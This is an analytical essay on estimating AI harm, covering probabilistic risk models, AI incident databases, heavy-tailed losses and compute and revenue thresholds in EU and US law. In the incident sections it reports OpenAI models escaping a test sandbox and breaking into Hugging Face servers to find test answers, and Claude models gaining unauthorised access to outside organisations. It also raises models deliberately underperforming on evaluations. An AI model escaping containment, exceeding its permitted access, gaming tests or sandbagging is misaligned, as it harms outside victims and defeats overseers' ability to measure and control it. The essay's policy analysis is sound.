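Wisakanto and colleagues avoid point estimates altogether in their 2025 adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI. They estimate the probability of a harmful scenario as

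P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

and place the answer in a band. Their severity bands run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combining severity with likelihood gives one of ten levels of risk. The bands span orders of magnitude. If each covered a factor of ten, the pilot's largest rise in expected loss, 2.6 times, would more often than not leave a scenario in the same band, while Righetti's sevenfold rise would usually move it up one. Bands this wide are honest about how little anyone knows, but they are useless for telling whether next year's model is somewhat more dangerous than this year's.

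They also search for risks more widely than SaferAI does. Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the areas of life it could affect. The assessors trace possible paths to harm both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming".

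### Experts, links and gaps

SaferAI approached 43 experts for the cybersecurity study, and nine took part. One expert estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate whatever the AI model could do. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as would be reasonable when experts disagree. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, so at least some of the ranges are poor guides to how wrong the estimates might be.

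The researchers reply that few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, that small panels are common in similar studies, and that published numbers let critics see where they disagree. Someone who thinks that 40 percent should be 15 percent can recalculate the loss, which nobody can do with a phrase such as "significant risk". This is a good reason to make numerical estimates, but it doesn't make the current ones more accurate.

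Another objection is that the stages of an attack may not be independent. Suppose that an attack has five stages and attackers pass each stage 50 percent of the time on average. If the stages were independent, 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, of attacks would succeed. But if half of the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass each stage 10 percent of the time, the average at each stage is still 50 percent, but almost 30 percent of attacks succeed.

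Murray and colleagues try to address this by asking experts for the probability of each stage given success at the one before. In the example, an expert should answer 50 percent for the first stage but 82 percent for the second, because most of the attackers who get that far are skilled. Multiplying the answers then gives the right result. This adjustment is demanding for someone filling in dozens of estimates, and nobody has tested whether experts make it.

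The method does not link the probability of success to the number of attackers, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. If AI doubles the success rate and this draws in twice as many gangs, expected losses quadruple. The risk model will show the full increase only if the experts happened to allow for it when they estimated the number of gangs.

The nine scenarios also leave out most of the 560 combinations. The selection favours attacks that were common in the past. The researchers defend this by arguing that truly new kinds of attack will probably be a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. New attacks also have no past rate to multiply. If no teenage hacker has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the expected loss without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any number gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the absolute number of attacks instead.

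The risk models also leave out defenders' reactions. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities and that victims don't improve their defences. They expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and say that later versions could include both safeguards and better defences. These assumptions push the estimates up, while leaving out some scenarios and rare, extremely costly attacks pushes them down, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

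Almost nobody has compared the estimates with what happened, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Agreement between Claude and human experts doesn't show that their estimates are accurate, and the researchers accept that both could be wrong. They propose to publish predictions before uplift trials and compare them with the results. They also point out that one of their ransomware models predicts a rise in attacks per gang, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, that is large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If a risk model predicted ten times the damage and losses hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against it. If losses did rise, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused, because AI capabilities and criminals' habits change together.

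### What nuclear engineers have that AI researchers lack

Most of these techniques come from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and traces its possible consequences. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and combine the probabilities to estimate how often the accident will happen.

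Links between failures also affect the risk. Suppose that a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail, and each pump fails on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on one occasion in 10,000. But if the pumps have a common cause of failure, such as a shared power supply that fails on one occasion in 1,000, both fail together on about one occasion in 900, or eleven times as often.

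AI risk models have their own common cause of error in the testing of the AI model. If testers fail to bring out the AI model's full ability, or it deliberately underperforms, the estimates for every stage of every attack will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included an explicit probability of this happening, its results would depend on that probability more than on any other number.

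Nuclear regulators also use expert elicitation, so relying on expert opinion doesn't by itself disqualify a risk model. But a reactor's designers know its parts and how they fit together, and can observe how often a valve or pump fails. Nobody can list a general-purpose AI model's possible failures in the same way. Jackson and colleagues add that its mistakes can look like correct answers and that its decision-making is opaque.

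American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the aircraft's design and the behaviour of its components. AI developers have no comparable design to calculate from, because they train a model as a whole instead of assembling it from parts they understand.

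Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the events they consider unacceptable. They recommend the same combination for AI, but think that meeting the fixed requirements will take new kinds of AI system whose safety developers can prove. They suggest one arrangement in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk set in advance, so developers would not have the final say on their own estimates.

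In response to the comparison, SaferAI's researchers say that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. But those industries learned from failures, and their designs changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful.

Participants in the 2026 workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper listed open problems in five areas: how to structure a risk model and whether to combine several; how much of the range of possible harms to cover, and in how much detail; how to gather evidence and expert opinion; how to check and update the results; and who should build, inspect and maintain the models. On the level of detail, SaferAI finds that small steps in an attack are easier to estimate and match benchmarks better, but that two experts may picture different ways of completing the same step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen.

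Jackson and colleagues conclude that better mathematics won't be enough without independent testing of AI models, rules about who may see the details, and institutions that keep the risk models up to date. The institutions matter because cybercriminals change their methods from year to year, and someone has to be responsible for updating the risk models to match.

### Risk models on the five tests

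Regulators can get the benchmark scores that a risk model uses before an AI model is released, and they can also run the risk model on hypothetical scores that no AI model has yet achieved. This is an advantage over uplift trials, which can only test existing models. The number of attackers and the share of people who would attempt an attack remain estimates even after release.

The human experts generally estimated more harm from more capable models, but the design of the studies encourages that result. Experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some in the pilot said they felt pressure to raise their answer each time. Claude's estimates sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, even though it was told that a model able to solve a hard task could also solve the easier ones.

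Risk models come closer than compute, benchmark scores or autonomy to meeting the requirement for a known shape and error, because they produce both a curve and a range. However, the range reflects how unsure the experts are. Nobody will know how accurate it is as a margin of error until someone compares enough predictions with outcomes, as the powder manufacturers did with records of explosions. Righetti's range also spans a factor of about 250, which is wide enough to support almost any policy.

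Users can adapt a risk model to different settings by changing the number of attackers, the victims' defences or the damage, but each estimate holds only for its own scenario. SaferAI needed nine risk models to cover part of cybercrime, and its models of ransomware against small and large companies produced different results for the same AI.

Risk models are easy to game while their inputs are so uncertain. A developer could lower the estimate by training its model to fail a few benchmark tasks, choosing cautious experts or leaving out an awkward scenario, and each choice might look reasonable. SaferAI publishes its assumptions for critics to examine, and Righetti's online calculator lets readers substitute their own. If a company were as open, an auditor could find the two or three numbers that most affect its estimate and ask where they came from.

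## What recorded incidents and losses show

The obvious way to check a risk model's estimates is to compare them with past losses. The powder manufacturers built their distance table from explosions with records of both the amount of explosive and the damage. Several organisations now collect reports of AI incidents, but they rarely learn the size of the loss, and they describe the AI system in too little detail to work out its training compute or capability score.

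### The main records

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, whose editors summarise public reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Both a death and a court filing that someone later corrected can qualify, but the standard entry doesn't grade severity. It names the developer, the organisation or person that used the system, the people harmed and the product, although the exact model may be unknown. It has no field for training compute.

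CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also labelled only a minority of the incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* explains that two annotators classify each of these incidents independently. The labels include the overall severity of harm and a rough level of autonomy.

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents by monitoring the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models search a feed of 150,000 articles a day for relevant events. Another model then reads three articles about each event and records the type of harm, its severity and who suffered it. The OECD doesn't mention compute or autonomy among these fields. The monitor also logs hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so a count of all its entries includes events that haven't caused any. In August 2026, for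 example, it picked up the launch of a service that lets AI agents trade cryptocurrency without built-in loss limits, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026).

In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a language model rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that these ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the data as of June 2026, which included 1,498 incidents with 30 ratings each, covering ten kinds of harm and three routes by which harm can arise. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. Giudici and colleagues point out that the steps between ratings may not be equal,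 so an average rating means little. The fields they list include the developer and the number of people affected, but not compute or autonomy.

AI companies have much better data on their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, but outsiders usually can't see it. The companies publish incidents as narratives, with no common scale of severity. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026.

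### The missing regression

Nobody appears to have published a statistical analysis of how losses vary with a model's compute, capability score or time horizon. The closest study of autonomy is *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts 695 incidents by how much the agent did on its own, to see whether each kind of failure unfolded differently at high autonomy. It reports how many incidents fell into each group but draws no conclusion from the counts, which depend on which failures became public.

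Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that someone could test:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and automation level) × average severity

They leave the test to future work and illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. They assume a possible loss of $500 million and a 90 percent chance that a failure would cause harm, and infer that the update had a 98 percent chance of failing. One accident can't support that inference, because a 90 percent chance of failure and a 98 percent chance of harm would fit the loss equally well. The formula also treats severity as independent of automation, but Knight was losing almost $10 million a minute, so a person who stopped the software sooner would have reduced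 the loss.

A proper regression might take the form

log(loss) = a + b × capability + c × autonomy + d × exposure + e × vulnerability + error

The coefficient b measures how steeply losses rise with capability when everything else stays the same. To estimate it, researchers would need to know the exact model in each incident, what the agent had permission to do, who was supervising it, what it could reach, how well defended its target was, and the loss in dollars or injuries. The equation covers only how bad incidents are, so to work out how often they happen, researchers would also need to know how often people used each model without incident.

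Loss figures would be especially hard to get. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) started with 84,373 cyber incidents and found loss figures for only 3,978, or about 5 percent. At that rate, the 1,600 incidents now in MIT's tracker would supply about 75 loss figures. The incidents also need to vary in severity. When *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted self-driving car incidents by severity, the weights made little difference because 96 percent of them were rated negligible or minor.

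### Six cases

These cases are a selection for contrast, not a representative sample.

| Case | Harm | System | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in to company servers | OpenAI models, one of them unreleased | A hacking test with safety filters off |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Direct effects that the prime minister called minor | An OpenAI agent | An Australian government data portal |
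| Binance, October 2026 | $6.34 billion stolen | Human thieves who used Binance's internal AI tool, among other means | A cryptocurrency exchange |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | At least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people | A formula that averaged income | Australian welfare payments |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2000s–2019 | At least 26,000 parents wrongly pursued for repayment | A risk-scoring model, strict rules and officials | The Dutch tax authority |
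| Minab school, 2026 | About 120 children killed | The Maven targeting system, whose part is disputed | US-Israeli air strikes on Iran |

OpenAI's models left their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face judged that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but far more slowly. Even for this much-discussed incident, basic facts are unsettled. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a report that three models took part, while the Assembly's paper puts the number at two. When KQED's article appeared, it was unclear whether the models had taken any customer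 data.

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach in September, three months after it happened, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" despite its minor effects.

The total stolen from Binance is fairly clear, but how much AI contributed to the theft is not. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) gives the loss as $6.34 billion. Binance says it has replaced 98 percent of that, which protects customers but doesn't recover the stolen money. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* reported an early estimate that other firms had frozen about $3 billion, so the thieves may have kept a little over half. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) summarises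 Binance's account, in which the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own AI tool. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, attributes the theft to North Koreans and expects AI to make such attacks worse soon.

ptd's formula starts from this theft. To assign AI a share of the loss, an investigator would have to establish whether the thieves, who spent months preparing, could have succeeded without AI.

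The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, dividing a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits, the formula assigned them A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and the government demanded that they repay benefits. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had collected about A$751 million this way.

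In the Netherlands, the tax authority's model helped select benefit claims for checking and used nationality as an input. Much of the harm came afterwards, when officials treated small errors as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon has not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Even if investigators agreed on every fact about the model,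 they would still have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to a system that suggested targets rather than to the people who approved them.

The Australian government used Robodebt, without legal authority, to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people, who then had to prove that they didn't owe it. Robodebt required no training compute and would score nothing on any benchmark, yet it did far more documented harm than the models that broke into Hugging Face. A function that predicts harm from capability alone can't explain that difference. Some definitions of AI would exclude Robodebt, however, and a regulator of frontier models could fairly consider it outside its remit.

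### Unreported incidents and uncounted uses

AI companies seldom report their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 9,001 incidents from three databases with companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed documents both before and after. The companies had reported only 33 of these (1.7 percent). Most of the rest of the record comes from journalists, who pay more attention to large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76 percent of the matched incidents.

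Some incidents are unknown even to the company responsible. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. KQED noted in July that no other leading developer had disclosed anything similar, though similar incidents may still have happened. California's law hadn't required OpenAI to report its case.

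Selective reporting can distort the apparent relation between capability and severity as well as the incident count. Suppose newspapers report every embarrassing mistake by a famous model but report an obscure model's mistakes only when somebody dies. The database will then show more harm per incident for obscure models, even if both kinds are equally dangerous.

A rate of harm is also hard to calculate without knowing how much people use AI. Self-driving cars are an exception, because American regulators have required crash reports since 2021 and analysts can estimate the distance driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives figures for both crashes and distance.

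| Year | Incidents | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 537 | 9.4 |
| 2025 | 1,021 | 5.4 |

The number of incidents nearly doubled while the rate fell by more than 40 percent, because the cars drove over three times as far. A regulator who saw only the number of incidents might think that the technology was getting worse. (To judge its net effect, the regulator would also need to subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same journeys.)

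In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempt the same calculation for the leading general-purpose models. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled each year while their usage index grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions and that the indices combine very different things. A message asking for a recipe counts as usage, although it carries almost none of the risk of an agent with access to a company's servers.

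### When a few events make up most of the loss

Some kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme events can outweigh all the others. Statisticians often describe them with a power law, in which the share of events with losses above x is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss in the data and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of α from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents and from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes.

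Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI incidents that each cost at least $10,000. The table compares a mild tail of losses with a tail like the one for nuclear accidents. It sets the largest loss at the level that one incident in 1,000 would exceed, the second largest at the level that two would exceed, and so on.

| | α = 2 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $14,000 | $27,000 |
| Largest loss | $320,000 | $193 million |
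| Total loss | $20 million | $540 million |
| Share of the total from the largest loss | 2% | 35% |
| Share from the ten largest | 8% | 74% |

The typical incident causes a small loss whether the distribution of losses has the lighter or the heavier tail. With the heavier tail, however, a database that missed only the largest incident would understate total losses by about a third. Including or excluding a single theft such as Binance's as an AI incident could then change the total more than hundreds of ordinary entries.

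Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem quickly. When α is 1 or less, the power law has no finite average, so the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as more incidents are added. With 10,000 incidents instead of 1,000, the average in the right-hand column would rise from about $540,000 to $1.5 million, even if nothing about AI had changed. Real losses have some upper limit, but the losses recorded so far may be far below it.

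This complicates another finding by Trout and colleagues, that the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The reason may well be that more capable systems are doing more important work, but a rise in the number of incidents could also produce this trend. With α at 0.7, four times as many incidents would make the worst one about seven times as costly, even if each incident were no more dangerous than before.

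Nobody knows the tail index for AI losses. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) explains that there are far too few very large events to test whether they follow a power law. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says that insurers have no history of AI catastrophes and must use figures from cloud outages and similar events instead.

### Two readings of the record

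These records may show that harm has so far depended more on where people use AI and who checks the results than on how capable the AI is. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal support this reading, as does the fall in incidents per unit of usage while models improved. The reading also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety isn't a property of a model. A government that accepted this reading would worry less about the next training run and more about which agencies can cut off someone's income without a person reviewing the file.

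The evidence for this reading is weaker than the contrast between the cases suggests. One case involved a weak system with great power over people, and the other a strong system that its victim soon caught. They differ in almost everything, so to isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to compare strong and weak models doing the same job. Capability also seems to matter more than it used to. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of reported incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused on purpose rose. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, and a fraudster needs a capable system to imitate someone's daughter on the phone.

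The other reading is that past incidents provide little evidence about catastrophes that only stronger models could make possible. If no model before 2026 could have helped a novice start an epidemic, the absence of such an epidemic before 2026 is not evidence that later models are safe. Even if capabilities had stopped improving, a short record could rule out only high rates of catastrophe. If an event has a constant rate and hasn't happened in T years, we can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. Ruling out the 1 percent yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that Righetti estimated would take about 300 years without one. Models that can complete the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network have existed for less than a year, so a clean record for them would still be compatible with a rate of three catastrophes a year.

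By the same arithmetic, the record can't confirm the frightening estimates either. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

I find the two readings compatible, because they concern different sizes of harm.

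## Thresholds in the EU AI Act, US federal orders and US state laws

The EU and California already regulate the most advanced AI models, without waiting for better records of harm, and New York and Illinois will join them in January 2027. Nearly all the rules use training compute, company revenue or both to determine who has to comply. California's law also sets the number of deaths or dollar amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe. No rule includes a formula for estimating deaths from training compute, and lawmakers have mostly left companies to work out that connection.

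### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026.

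The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without specifying an amount of harm. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

That definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the class without becoming any safer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in July 2024, but its capability score of 129 is now 40 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Fraudsters can still use it for everything they could in 2024.

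Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue to the Commission under Article 52 that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, such as one that, like DeepSeek-V3, matches Llama with a tenth of the compute.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for such a designation:

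- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the number of business and individual users

The user numbers measure exposure, which training compute leaves out. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the annex gives no weights for its criteria, so nobody can calculate whether a weak model with many users is worse than a strong one with few.

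The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to count operations. Developers must include the compute used for training after pretraining and for generating synthetic data. Their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, which is strict given how loosely compute predicts capability.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore teach Llama to hack, using a tenth of the compute Meta used to train it, without becoming responsible for the result as its developer. Reinforcement learning can change a model greatly with less compute than that.

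The same month, independent experts finished a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code comes closer to measuring harm than the Act does. Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They may add estimates of probability and severity. They decide where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable, and must justify both decisions to the Commission.

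The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, to account for better algorithms and chips. In November 2025 it proposed amending the Act to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but it did not propose changing the presumption.

### Federal orders and drafts

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

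The order defined its target models by their dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. It used operation counts as a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had replaced the counts.

An export rule that the department issued in the Biden administration's last days also used 10^26. It would have required a licence to send the weights of a closed model above that line to many countries, and would have capped the computing power of the chips that most countries could import. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, since officials can't stop the export of a file that is already public. But those models are likely to be more harmful, because users who have a model's weights can strip its safeguards. In May 2025, two days before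 companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

Federal policy in 2026 has relied less on numbers. An executive order of June 2 set up voluntary reviews of frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The same month, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to end public access to its Mythos technology (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

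Officials who judge one model at a time can use test results and intelligence reports that no statute could list in advance. But a developer can't plan for a limit it learns about only when the government contacts it, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat two equally dangerous models alike.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would sort developers by revenue. A company that trains a frontier model would count as a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and as a "large" one above $500 million. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would fall outside both categories, however dangerous its model. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, and the draft also provides for third-party audits and protects whistleblowers.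 DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page text within hours.

### Anthropic's proposal and the objection to it

Anthropic (2026) proposed closing that gap by counting spending as well as revenue. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three), hire independent evaluators and publish a risk report every six months.

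The lower compute threshold would cover many models that the American threshold misses, probably including some of Anthropic's. But at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of that progress. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, thinks 10^25 is already too low. In October 2026 he attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

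Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford that, and the price will fall. The financial tests in Anthropic's June framework remove most of this problem, because few startups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. The bill won't cover most of Silicon Valley if it keeps those tests, but Sacks is probably right if it drops them.

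The two sides disagree about which companies can handle the paperwork. Neither has offered evidence that a model trained with 10^25 operations can do a particular amount of damage, or that one trained with 10^26 can do more.

Other federal proposals have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's plan for a federal law for describing how it would override state laws in far more detail than its thresholds or how anyone would measure them. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November with a new category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. This category concerns how a developer makes its models, and a count of deaths or dollars can't measure that risk in advance.

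### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Modified versions of these models had a separate test, with a cost threshold of $10 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation each year and let a state agency change the operations threshold. The dollar test would have weakened as training became cheaper, unless the agency compensated by changing the operations threshold.

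California's SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or similar harm. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

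A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by shifting compute to later stages of training. Unlike the EU's guidelines, it doesn't explicitly mention compute used for synthetic data.

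Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

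The legislature's stated aim in setting a revenue threshold was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, not to measure exposure. Revenue is still some indication of exposure, since a company with higher sales usually has more users. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. They also dropped models below the compute threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

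According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power, and the state's Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the definitions every year. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

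The department has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. Both requirements are sensible and close to two of the five tests. But the department's task is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", and its list of considerations doesn't include how much harm a model above or below the threshold could do. If the definition followed the frontier exactly, the law would stop covering last year's most capable models whenever better ones appeared.

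### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
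- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

For each rule, the table lists the size of the harm and the quantity that determines whether a model or developer is covered. For New York, it uses the version of the law that the legislature first passed.

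| Rule | Compute trigger | Money trigger | Harm in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
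| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or research spending over $1 billion | In line with SB 53's |

Lawmakers doubled the dollar figure for harm between SB 1047 and SB 53 but left the number of operations the same. If they had believed that the number of operations determines the size of the harm, they would have needed to change both figures or explain why they changed only one.

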